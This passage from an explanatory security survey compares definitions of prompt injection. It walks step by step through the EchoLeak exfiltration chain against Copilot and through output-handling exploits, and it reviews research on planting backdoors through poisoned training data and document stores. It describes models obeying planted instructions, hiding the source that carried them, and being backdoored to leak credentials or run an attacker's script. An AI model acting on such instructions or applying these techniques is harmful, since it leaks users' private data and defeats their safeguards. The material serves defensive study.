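| NIST, agent hijacking | Yes | No | Yes | Agents |
| *SoK: PIAtlas*, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any use of a model with a policy to violate |

### Five hard cases

The differences in the table matter only if they change how people classify real cases. They do in some of the five cases below, but in one the difficulty has a different cause.

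OWASP counts a user jailbreaking a chatbot as prompt injection. Liu and colleagues don't, because the user is giving the instruction, not tampering with the data. NIST's term doesn't apply either, because no third party has planted anything. For Willison and *SoK: PIAtlas*, it depends on whether the user got around a rule in the developer's prompt or one the model learned in training.

**A log file happens to contain an instruction.** Suppose an agent is investigating why a company's nightly stock update failed. In the server log, it finds a line that a programmer wrote for human operators, recommending that they empty the data folder and start again. The agent does so and deletes a day's orders. This is prompt injection under OWASP's 2025 wording, because input changed the model's behaviour in a way nobody intended. The other four definitions don't cover it, because there was no attacker.

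MITRE distinguishes a weakness from an attack pattern. The log file exposed the same weakness that an attacker would have used, but there was no attack. A developer can reasonably ignore the difference because the repair is the same, but it matters when counting attacks, because a count that follows OWASP's definition will include accidents.

Suppose a user asks an agent to install a program by following its README, a text file that comes with software and usually explains how to install it. The agent has to obey instructions that a stranger wrote. No definition counts this as an injection, as long as the instructions are honest. But *SoK: PIAtlas* describes a well-behaved model as one that treats retrieved material strictly as data, and a model that always did so couldn't follow the README.

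Suppose that step four is to download and run a helper program, which turns out to be spyware. Legitimate READMEs often contain steps like this. In 2024 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, attacked a demonstration version of Claude that could operate a computer. As Willison describes it, Rehberger's web page asked the computer to download a file and launch it. There was no trickery in the wording. *On Task, Off Track* specifies that a planted instruction can't authorise anything beyond the user's request. That rule is enough when the request is to summarise a page, but not when it is to do what the file says. The definitions agree about READMEs, but applying any of them requires knowing how much the user authorised, which Dana didn't specify.

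**A review praises a product to sway a shopping agent.** Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, described prompt injection in October 2025 as hiding malicious instructions in websites, emails or other sources. Willison quotes him as saying that the aim can be "as simple as trying to bias the agent's opinion while shopping". A review with a hidden order to recommend a certain toaster is clearly an injection. If the seller writes a fake review that only says the toaster is excellent, it contains no instruction, so Liu and colleagues' definition excludes it. OWASP's might include it, but a shopping agent is supposed to let reviews influence it, so it is hard to say which behaviour was unintended.

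Many reviews are hard to classify as either prompt injection or ordinary opinion. A happy customer might write "Anyone comparing toasters should buy this one," but so might a seller who hopes a model will obey it. An agent that then recommends the toaster may have treated the sentence as an order or as evidence, and the recommendation looks the same in both cases.

**Someone plants a false fact.** Suppose someone with access to Dana's document store changes the firm's payment terms from 60 days to 10, and her assistant passes this on to a supplier. The assistant found the right passage and reported it accurately, as its developer intended. Liu and colleagues take "prompt" to mean an instruction, with or without data, so they would not count planting false data alone as prompt injection. Their CV example shows how narrow the distinction is. An applicant who lies about having five years of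 PyTorch experience gets the same "yes" as one who plants a command, but only the planted command is prompt injection.

OWASP's wording would cover the false fact, since it changed the output in a way the developer didn't intend, but most people would call it poisoning or fraud. Willison's definition is ambiguous here, because the false page is untrusted text that the application joined to a trusted prompt, but the page gives no orders.

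| Case | Willison | Liu and colleagues | OWASP (2025) | NIST | *SoK: PIAtlas* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User jailbreaks a chatbot | Depends where the rule is | No | Yes | No | Depends where the rule is |
| Log file contains an instruction by chance | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| User wants an honest README followed | No | No | No | No | No |
| Fake review contains only praise | Unclear | No | Arguably | No | No |
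| Planted false fact | Unclear | No | Yes, read literally | No | No |

A model that followed instructions only from the system prompt and the user would ignore the advice in the log file and a hidden order in a review. It would still treat the false payment terms and the fake praise as true, so those are not failures to separate instructions from data, and there is a good case for not counting them as prompt injection. Developers can't simply aim to build such a model, because it would be useless for installing software from a README.

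Even this test can miss an attack split across several inputs. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies indirect injections along nine dimensions, includes such attacks, in which each input supplies part of the instructions or data. A document containing only a false account number could be half of one, yet it has no instructions for a test to detect.

### Why the text alone can't settle it

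*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes both direct and indirect injections as relying on surface-level patterns in text that compete with or override the system's instructions. Many attacks do contain such patterns, like the stock phrase telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, but Rehberger's web page contained none. And if Dana's IT department emails a warning that quotes a typical injection word for word, the email is harmless as long as her assistant only summarises it.

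Concealment is better evidence, but it is not conclusive. Web pages contain hidden text for good reasons, such as image descriptions for blind readers. Whether text is hidden also depends on how someone views the page. An instruction in a comment in the page's code is invisible on screen but readable to anyone who opens the code, so *The Devil is in the Context* records visibility for a specified view.

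Knowing whether the author had permission to post a text does little to establish whether it is a prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of injections on the public web, investigated whether content owners, users or platform operators had introduced them. Owners can write anything on their own sites, and the text can still be an attack on a visitor's assistant. Knowing whether the application trusted the source isn't enough either. *The Devil is in the Context* includes instructions from trusted as well as untrusted sources in its definition, and the system's policy determines which sources are trusted.

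To classify a case, an analyst needs to know what the user asked for, what the application's policy allowed, who wrote the text and why, and whether the model acted on it as an instruction. A record of the incident may contain none of this information. The public record of the GitLab flaw, for example, includes the label "prompt injection" but no explanation of how the attacker's text reached the model. Two careful analysts using the same definition can fill such gaps differently, so a tighter definition would make classification more consistent only up to a point.

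### Images, audio, tools and memory

In the first examples, the attack was a sentence that someone typed. Every new kind of input has since given attackers another way in.

In 2023 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and that October Willison collected several demonstrations of prompt injection through them. One image contained a written instruction to stop describing the image and say hello, and the model did. Goodside uploaded what looked like a blank white square and asked what it said. The square contained off-white text instructing the model to say that it didn't know and to mention a sale at a cosmetics shop, and it did both. Such an image gets past a filter that examines only the user's typed words, but it works for the same reason as the translation example, because the model obeys an instruction in material that it was supposed to describe.

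Speech can also carry a prompt injection if software transcribes it for a model or the model listens to it directly. In a 2023 interview, Willison imagined spies who know that an army uses a language model to analyse recordings of their conversations, so they say out loud that the model should report nothing in the area. He stressed that, as far as he knew, this was fiction.

Tool descriptions were a less obvious addition. An outside firm may write them, and an instruction planted in one can reach the model before it reads any email, among material that developers tend to treat as their own. Stored memory, where an assistant keeps notes for later conversations, can make an attack last longer. If the model saves a planted instruction as a note, it may read and follow the note weeks after the original email is gone.

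None of this changes the basic mechanism, but some of these attacks don't fit the formal definitions. Liu and colleagues define the attack as a joining of strings, and *SoK: PIAtlas* defines it as a sequence of tokens from the model's vocabulary, so neither formula literally describes a photograph. An attack through a tool description may also fall outside Liu and colleagues' definition, because they assume that the attacker can't change the application's instructions, and a tool description is arguably part of those instructions. OWASP's vaguer wording fits these attacks better, since an image, a voice and a saved note are all input that can change a model's behaviour. OWASP already said in 2025 that people need not be able to see the input. Invicti reports that OWASP expanded the entry in 2026 to cover attacks across different media and through memory, but the 2025 definition already allowed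 for most of this.

### Why there are so many names

Several terms besides "agent hijacking" refer to prompt injection or a form of it. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* gives "prompt poisoning" as a common synonym, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* discusses prompt injection under the heading "instruction hijacking". Microsoft calls the indirect kind "cross-prompt injection". "Tool poisoning" usually means hiding instructions in a tool's description, and "promptware" means injected text that behaves like malicious software.

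The names vary partly because each describes a different aspect of the same attack. "Agent hijacking" refers to the effect, "tool poisoning" to the route, and "promptware" to the planted text. Someone who sells a scanner for tool descriptions, or tests agents for a government, has good reason to prefer a name for the part they work on.

The other likely reason is that the original term became too broad. Once "prompt injection" could mean a user coaxing a chatbot into swearing, people worried about instructions hidden in strangers' emails needed a narrower term. Willison anticipated this in his March 2024 post. He compared coining a term to releasing open-source software, because somebody has to maintain both, and admitted that he hadn't maintained his term well enough and that it might be too late to start.

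The new names overlap too. "Prompt poisoning" sounds like a kind of data poisoning, but *When the Spec Sheet Lies* uses it for attacks on a trained model while it is running. OWASP's separate list for agents includes "Memory & Context Poisoning". If a stranger's email gets Dana's assistant to save an instruction in its memory, one analyst could file the incident under that entry and another under prompt injection in OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications.

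## Insecure output handling: one exploit in several categories

A planted instruction does damage only when something outside the model acts on what the model writes, either a person, as when Dana pressed "send", or another program. Insecure output handling, called improper output handling since 2025, is the mistake of passing model output to a browser, database or other component without the checks an application would give to a stranger's input.

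Security analysts describe flaws like this in terms of a source, where untrusted data enters a program, and a sink, where the program acts on data in a way that can do harm. In ordinary web software the source is often a form that visitors fill in, but here it is the model. Anyone who can get text into the model's context can influence its output, so that output is untrusted even when the developers chose the model themselves. tianpan.co's *Output As Payload* (2026), a personal blog post, calls a model under the influence of indirect prompt injection "a malicious upstream by definition".

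### A reply that becomes a script

Suppose Dana's firm also sells spare parts online, and its website uses a model to summarise customer reviews. One reviewer's text gets the model to end its summary with a few lines of JavaScript, the language of programs that run inside web pages. The site inserts the summary straight into the page. The visitor's browser can't distinguish the script from the firm's own code, so it runs the script with the same access. The script could read the visitor's past orders or change the delivery address. This is cross-site scripting (XSS), a familiar attack on websites, with the model as the source and the browser as the sink.

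The usual remedy is to encode the output for its destination. Before inserting the summary, the site replaces every character that has a special meaning in a web page with a code that makes the browser display the character instead of acting on it. The opening bracket `<`, for example, becomes `&lt;`. The reviewer has still fooled the model, but visitors only see some odd text at the end of a summary, and nothing runs.

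Other sinks need different treatment. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man recommends parameterised queries for databases, where the developer fixes the command in advance and sends the values separately, so no value can change the command. The centre also advises against ever automatically passing model output to a shell, a program that runs typed commands. None of this is new, and OWASP's remedies read "like a 2010 web-app primer", according to tianpan.co.

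Encoding works for the review summary because the summary doesn't need to contain a program. It doesn't help when the application is supposed to interpret the output. A coding agent exists to run commands that a model writes, and encoding them would stop them from running. A chat application has to interpret some of the output and refuse the rest. Users like headings and links, so the model writes its replies in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting, and the application converts them for display.

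Even OWASP doesn't clearly separate bad input from badly handled output. In one scenario in its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, which closely resembles the review example, a user's prompt gets a web application to return JavaScript that runs in a victim's browser. OWASP mentions that the application didn't sanitise its output, but then attributes the attack to "insufficient validation of prompts". That failure to check the input would make the case prompt injection.

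### How EchoLeak worked

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending a single email. Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft used to catch prompt injections before they reached the model. According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Aim Labs did this easily by writing the instructions as if they were for the employee who received the email and never mentioning AI.

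Copilot then had to retrieve the email. It would normally retrieve an email on one subject only when somebody asked about that subject, but RAG systems commonly split long documents into chunks and match each chunk separately. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email with many sections, each with a heading on a common workplace topic, such as leave of absence, followed by the same instructions. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying".

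Aim Labs also considered altering characters in the text, which changes its embedding but leaves it readable to a language model. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered version fell as low as 0.7 (1 means the embeddings point in the same direction). The phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science" had a higher similarity to each other. But Aim Labs didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, and the headings were enough.

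When an employee asked about one of the topics, the attacker's instructions entered the context along with the employee's chat history and any internal documents Copilot had retrieved. The instructions were to find the most sensitive information there and put it in a web address on the attacker's server, which Copilot then output as a link.

Copilot's application was supposed to remove links to outside sites. In Markdown, a link's address can come immediately after its text or on a separate line that the text refers to. The application removed the first kind of link but missed the second. An employee who clicked on the remaining link would have sent the data to the attacker.

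Aim Labs then removed the need for a click by having the model write an image instead of a link. Browsers fetch images automatically when they display a page, and each request includes the image's address. Here the address contained the stolen data, so the request leaked it whether or not an image came back.

The last obstacle was a content security policy (CSP), a list of the sites from which a page may load images and other material. Microsoft's policy didn't allow the attacker's server, but it allowed many of Microsoft's own services. Aim Labs found that SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, would fetch an outside address, though only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A service belonging to Teams, Microsoft's chat program, would do so without an invitation. The browser therefore requested the image through Teams, which sent the request, along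 with the data, to the attacker's server. The email also included a request not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, which kept it out of the sources that Copilot cited.

Aim Labs calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to click on anything, though they must still ask Copilot something that brings up the email.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, dates Microsoft's first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers. When it disclosed the flaw in June, it said it had fully mitigated the problem and customers didn't need to do anything, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. SC Media reported that Microsoft also said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

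Microsoft's changes are less clear. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now strips embedded images and the second kind of link from content arriving from outside. They add that the patches "reportedly" introduced options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts. Both changes would limit what a stranger's instructions could do, but neither would make the model better at ignoring them.

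### Seven labels for one attack

EchoLeak fits seven of the ten entries in OWASP's 2026 list, some much better than others.

| OWASP entry | What it describes in EchoLeak | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An outsider's email gave the model instructions | Assume that the model will sometimes obey, and limit what it can do and what its output can reach |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data left the company | Restrict the data available to the model, and scan its output for secrets |
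| Excessive agency | Copilot could combine outside email with any file the employee could open | Reduce its permissions |
| Data and model poisoning | The email sat in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it | Check where content came from before a model can retrieve it |
| Hidden context exposure | The attacker obtained text from the context | Keep secrets out of the context |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | One email matched many different questions | Control access to the document store, and check retrieved text before using it |
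| Improper output handling | The application displayed an image whose address the model had written | Remove outside images and links, or stop the browser from loading them |

EchoLeak fits most naturally under prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and improper output handling. Excessive agency fits less well because Copilot didn't call a tool to send the data. Archestra's *Data exfiltration via Markdown image tags* points out that the chat window itself sends the request, so an assistant that can't send email can still leak data. The excessive agency label still leads to a good remedy. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. The remedy for hidden context exposure, keeping private documents out of the model's context, is useless here because companies buy Copilot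 to read those documents.

The remedies also overlap, so a developer who started from either label would do some of the same work. The table's advice for prompt injection, which summarizes OWASP's 2026 recommendations as Infosecurity Magazine reported them, includes limiting what a model's output can reach. That is also a large part of output handling.

The people who have labelled EchoLeak disagree. Ravia filed it under "LLM01, LLM02 and LLM04", with LLM01 as the best fit, but didn't name the edition. LLM01 means prompt injection in both the 2023 and 2025 lists, but LLM02 changed from insecure output handling to sensitive information disclosure, and LLM04 from model denial of service to data and model poisoning. EchoLeak didn't overload anything, so Ravia probably meant the 2025 list, in which case none of the three labels is output handling.

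Reddy and Gujral labelled each step separately and used the 2023 entries, although the 2025 edition had been out for ten months. They put the link under insecure output handling and the image under sensitive information disclosure, even though the application makes the same mistake in both cases by displaying an address that the model wrote. They also suggested overreliance, an eighth possible label, for the request not to mention the email.

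Microsoft's own record labels the vulnerability in three ways. Its title, as reproduced by GCVE (2025), gives the harm, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability". The description gives the technique, "Ai command injection". The record also lists a weakness from MITRE's catalogue, which was CWE-77, command injection, until the broader CWE-74 replaced it on 20 February 2026, according to the history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

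Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the wording of CWE-74, which covers software that builds a command or other data from outside input without neutralising parts that could change how a "downstream component" interprets the result. In EchoLeak, that component could be the model, which interpreted the email, or the browser, which interpreted the model's reply, so the new label fits both prompt injection and output handling. MITRE's more specific entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, was already seven months old when Microsoft published the record.

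Microsoft returned to CWE-77 in June 2026 for another Copilot flaw with the same title, CVE-2026-42824. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes the flaw in one sentence that doesn't explain how the attack worked, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the two flaws are different or just labeled differently.

Even EchoLeak's severity score depends on where an analyst draws the vulnerability's boundaries. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, and the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Microsoft counted damage spreading beyond the vulnerable component and a small effect on data integrity, both of which the database's score left out.

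### Cause, repair or harm

An analyst who can record only one label for EchoLeak must decide whether to name the first cause, the step easiest to fix, or the harm.

Ravia chose the first cause. Everything after the email depended on the model obeying the email, and would have even if the attacker had found another way to get the data out. But Ravia also considered "prompt injection" too broad to guide a defence and proposed a narrower term, "LLM scope violation". An LLM scope violation occurs when instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent.

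Ravia argues for the narrower term by analogy with memory errors. "Buffer overflow" describes a large family of bugs in which a program writes past the end of the space set aside for some data. Naming one type, the stack overflow, was important for developing "stack canaries", values that a program places in memory and checks for signs of that error. The analogy is reasonable, but a canary works because the program knows exactly what value to expect. It is much harder to check whether a user agreed to let an email influence what Copilot did with a contract. Aim Labs also had a commercial reason to like the new term, since it had developed a product to block scope violations.

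Willison (2025) saw less need for a new category. He described EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in "a dozen different products". In his account, the danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The term "scope violation" covers the first two but not the third, which Microsoft's link filter and CSP failed to block.

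Classifying EchoLeak by its easiest repair would make it a case of improper output handling. Reddy and Gujral compared several defences without running experiments. They expected that marking outside content with tags would help against the injection but not stop the automatic leak, while a strict CSP would stop the leak without affecting the injection. Their reasoning is sound as long as "strict" means that none of the allowed sites will forward a request.

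That condition is hard to meet. Microsoft already had a link filter and a CSP, but the filter didn't recognise a standard way of writing a link, and the CSP allowed a service that would fetch any address. Superhuman AI, an email assistant, had a similar problem. Willison reported in January 2026 that an injection in one email had got it to send the contents of dozens of others to an attacker's Google Form. Its CSP allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms, and a form saves data sent to it in the address of a request. Willison called the CSP rule the root cause, though by Ravia's reasoning it would have been the email.

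Customers most need to know what harm was done, and outsiders can often see it even when the company explains nothing else. But the harm is the least useful label for anyone trying to fix the problem, because the same harm can have unrelated causes, as with Dana's leaked prices.

Recording every step at which a safeguard failed is better for planning defences. In EchoLeak, those steps include at least prompt injection and output handling. The first cause is the best single label for counting attacks, because it stays the same if the vendor chooses a different repair or the attacker deletes files instead of stealing them. But whoever assigns the label has to know the cause, and they can't learn it from a record as short as Microsoft's.

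### Why the entry fell while its scope grew

Output handling most recently fell from fifth to tenth, in an edition that also widened the entry. According to Invicti, the entry now covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in a model's output, which is how EchoLeak extracted data. It also covers terminals and code editors that act on ANSI escape sequences.

A terminal is a window for typing commands and reading the results as text. Escape sequences are strings of characters that it treats as instructions instead of displaying, for example to change the text's colour or move the cursor. If a model's output contains them, the terminal becomes a sink. *Terminal DiLLMa*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, demonstrates a leak of this kind in which the terminal looks up a domain name. If the name contains stolen data, the lookup delivers it to whoever runs the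 domain. The attack is more reliable when the model can run code, because code can produce any characters the attacker needs. The remedy is again to encode the output for its destination, here by replacing each control character with a visible caret and another character.

Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) describes a related trick, in which escape sequences disguise malicious text in an MCP tool's description. The version of Claude Code that Trail of Bits tested, 0.2.76, didn't filter these sequences out of tool descriptions or outputs. The dangerous text comes from whoever runs the tool, not from the model, so this isn't strictly a failure to handle model output, although the same encoding would fix it.

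The category fell to the bottom of the ranking even as it grew. Its remedies are conventional and well understood, but they already were in 2023, when the entry ranked second, so they could explain the fall only if developers had since become much better at applying them. There is little sign of that in the record of image-based leaks. Willison has tagged at least 41 posts about attacks that get private data out of chatbots, and Archestra was still explaining in 2026 why the image method works.

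Invicti attributes output handling's fall from fifth to tenth in the 2026 list to other entries becoming more urgent. There are good reasons why three of the five entries below it moved ahead. Agents became more common, resource-intensive computations became easier to trigger, and misinformation rose because of incident records. A fourth, hidden context exposure, at least covers more than it used to. But vector and embedding weaknesses also overtook output handling, and Invicti reports no change in that entry's scope. Invicti's explanation fits the earlier fall from second to fifth better. Sensitive information disclosure, supply chain and poisoning overtook output handling then, and Wilson could cite repeated leaks and actual cases of poisoned models and datasets.

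People may also be filing output-handling failures under other headings. EchoLeak would be an example, since Microsoft titled it an information disclosure and Ravia prefers to call it prompt injection. Incident records first counted toward the ranking in 2026, so misfiled records can't explain the earlier fall, though they might have contributed to the later one. If they did, the missing cases probably went to sensitive information disclosure, which ranks high in both the votes and the incident records, rather than to prompt injection, which would miss the top ten on incidents alone. Labelling habits could also have affected the votes, because someone who thinks of EchoLeak as prompt injection has no reason to count it when judging output handling. Separate vote and incident ranks for output handling would help to test this, but Invicti gives only the combined rank.

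## Poisoning: from training data to document stores and memory

The EchoLeak email sat in a mailbox until an employee's question brought it into Copilot's context. An attacker can also plant text much earlier, in a model's training data. Training-data poisoning means adding or changing training examples to alter how the finished model behaves. The crudest form makes the model worse at everything. A backdoor is more selective: the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in its input, and then it does what the attacker wanted. Backdoors are hard to find because people who test a model have no reason to type the trigger.

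Developers train a model in stages, and an attacker can poison the data used in any of them. The first stage, pretraining, uses an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web. Fine-tuning then uses far fewer examples, which developers or their contractors write or select to turn the model into a useful assistant.

### Buying a share of the data

Researchers used to measure poisoning mainly by the share of the training data an attacker controlled. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work mostly assumed 5% or less, since an outsider can influence only a small part of the data.

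It was less clear how an outsider could get anything into the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two cheap ways in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. One relies on the fact that many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the images later. Some of the domains on such a list expire, and anyone can buy them and serve different images from the same addresses. They called this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads the images see different things. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets.

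The other method, frontrunning, works on sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's moderators revert most vandalism within minutes, but the site publishes regular downloadable snapshots, and its software copies articles into them in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied gets the edit into the snapshot, where it stays even after a moderator corrects the live page.

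At the time, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. They recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of every item, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the content does. Six of the ten datasets adopted the idea. Checking the hashes stops split-view poisoning, but it also rejects images that their owners have only resized. It doesn't help if a page was already malicious when somebody added it to the list.

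### The 250-document experiment

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of a pretraining dataset. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share is 260 million tokens. Developers train larger models on more text, so if attackers always needed a fixed share, large models would be safer than small ones because attackers would have to poison more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller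 sizes on half and on double that amount of text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. They ran each setup three times, which made 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. This attack isn't very alarming, but the researchers could measure its effect right after pretraining, without fine-tuning the model first.

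They gave each model 300 ordinary openings, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the text it wrote. Perplexity is low when text is predictable and high when it is close to random. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training at every model size, while text written without the trigger stayed coherent. The attack failed with 100 documents.

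The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the standard training data for the smallest and largest models, that is

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.0035\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The share fell by a factor of about 22, and the attack worked equally well. (In the smallest run of all, where a 600-million-parameter model learned from only 6 billion tokens, the share was 0.007%.)

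Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two further sets of tests. In the first, they taught a half-trained open model, Pythia, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

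The 250-document figure has been repeated much more widely than its limits. Producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a pretraining backdoor survives realistic fine-tuning. In the Pythia tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) sensibly concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data.

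### What more harmful backdoors take

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor meant to make an agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained each model on entirely clean data to work as an agent that types commands.

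The experiment compared two triggers. One was a row of unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might already exist on the target's machine. After all the clean training, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with such a path and 10.5% of prompts with the punctuation. In a single attempt, the rates were 50.9% with the path and 1.8% with the punctuation. Unpoisoned models never produced the command.

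Clean fine-tuning made this backdoor more effective. For the file-path trigger, the 32-attempt rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the first round of fine-tuning, probably because the model had to learn the conversation format before it could act on anything.

But 0.1% of that dataset is roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues planted only 250, the success rate was 0.0% at every model size they tried. With 2,500 documents and the punctuation trigger, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000, the rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each of those figures comes from one training run, and results varied enormously between runs, so they are weak evidence for any pattern. A fixed number of documents may still be enough for this behaviour too, but it would have to be more than 250.

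Fine-tuning gives a clearer result. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a tool-using agent to behave well until the system date reached 2026, and then to send the user's credentials to an attacker while still carrying out the user's request. Across 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when those examples made up nearly half the data, but runs with about 1,000 or more commonly did. Chance mattered a lot near the threshold, where four runs with the same mix of data ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

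| Experiment | Behaviour | Poisoned examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | 100 | Failed |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 | Worked at every size |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, then clean fine-tuning | Run an attacker's script | 250 | Failed at every size |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, then clean fine-tuning | Run an attacker's script | About 500,000 | Worked, much better in larger models |
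| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | Send credentials to an attacker | Under 750 | Never installed |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | Send credentials to an attacker | 1,000 or more | Commonly installed |

The share of poisoned data still matters in other ways. In Pallakonda and colleagues' runs, a model trained on more poisoned than clean examples often sent the credentials without any trigger, which would make it easy to catch. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can help a behaviour pass from one model to another. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second model trained only on them kept answering in English. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the second model answered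 in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael. Their explanation is that without the clean lists for contrast, the training data doesn't show whether the odd behaviour is tied to the name or to the task of continuing a list.

For general damage, the poisoned share of the training data may well be the right measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a random part of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, roughly followed $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and how long it trained. "Poisoning" therefore covers two attacks that scale differently, and a claim about how much poison a model can tolerate is meaningless unless it specifies the attack.

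It isn't clear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the success rate for the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the reverse after clean fine-tuning. They planted a preference for one company over a competitor, using pairs such as Airbus and Boeing. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two results may not conflict, because a preference isn't a backdoor and these models were tiny. Neither result reliably predicts how models hundreds of times larger would behave.

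Graf and colleagues also estimated how hard it would be to get poisoned text into a pretraining dataset through the comment sections of websites. They simulated the attack on stored copies of pages, and multiplied the chances of success at each step:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The first number is the share of pages with comments, the second is the chance that a planted comment is still there after text extraction, and the third is the chance that the page then passes the developer's quality filters. At 0.13%, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would have to comment on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated tools.

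The 190,000 comments in the simulation may not be enough for a backdoor, because they averaged 37.5 words, much shorter than the documents in the 250-document experiment. Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks, the only kind known to work with 250 documents, but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

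### Poisoned document stores

Most companies that use language models never train one, but many keep a document store for retrieval. Poisoning a store takes much less text than poisoning training data, because the planted passage only has to rank above the other passages that answer the same question.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, worked out what such a passage needs. The attacker picks a question and a false answer. In the paper's example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the answer is Tim Cook, the head of Apple. The passage has to resemble the question closely enough for the application to retrieve it, and it has to persuade the model once it is in the context. Zou and colleagues built the passage, $P$, from a separate piece of text for each job:

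$$P = S \oplus I$$

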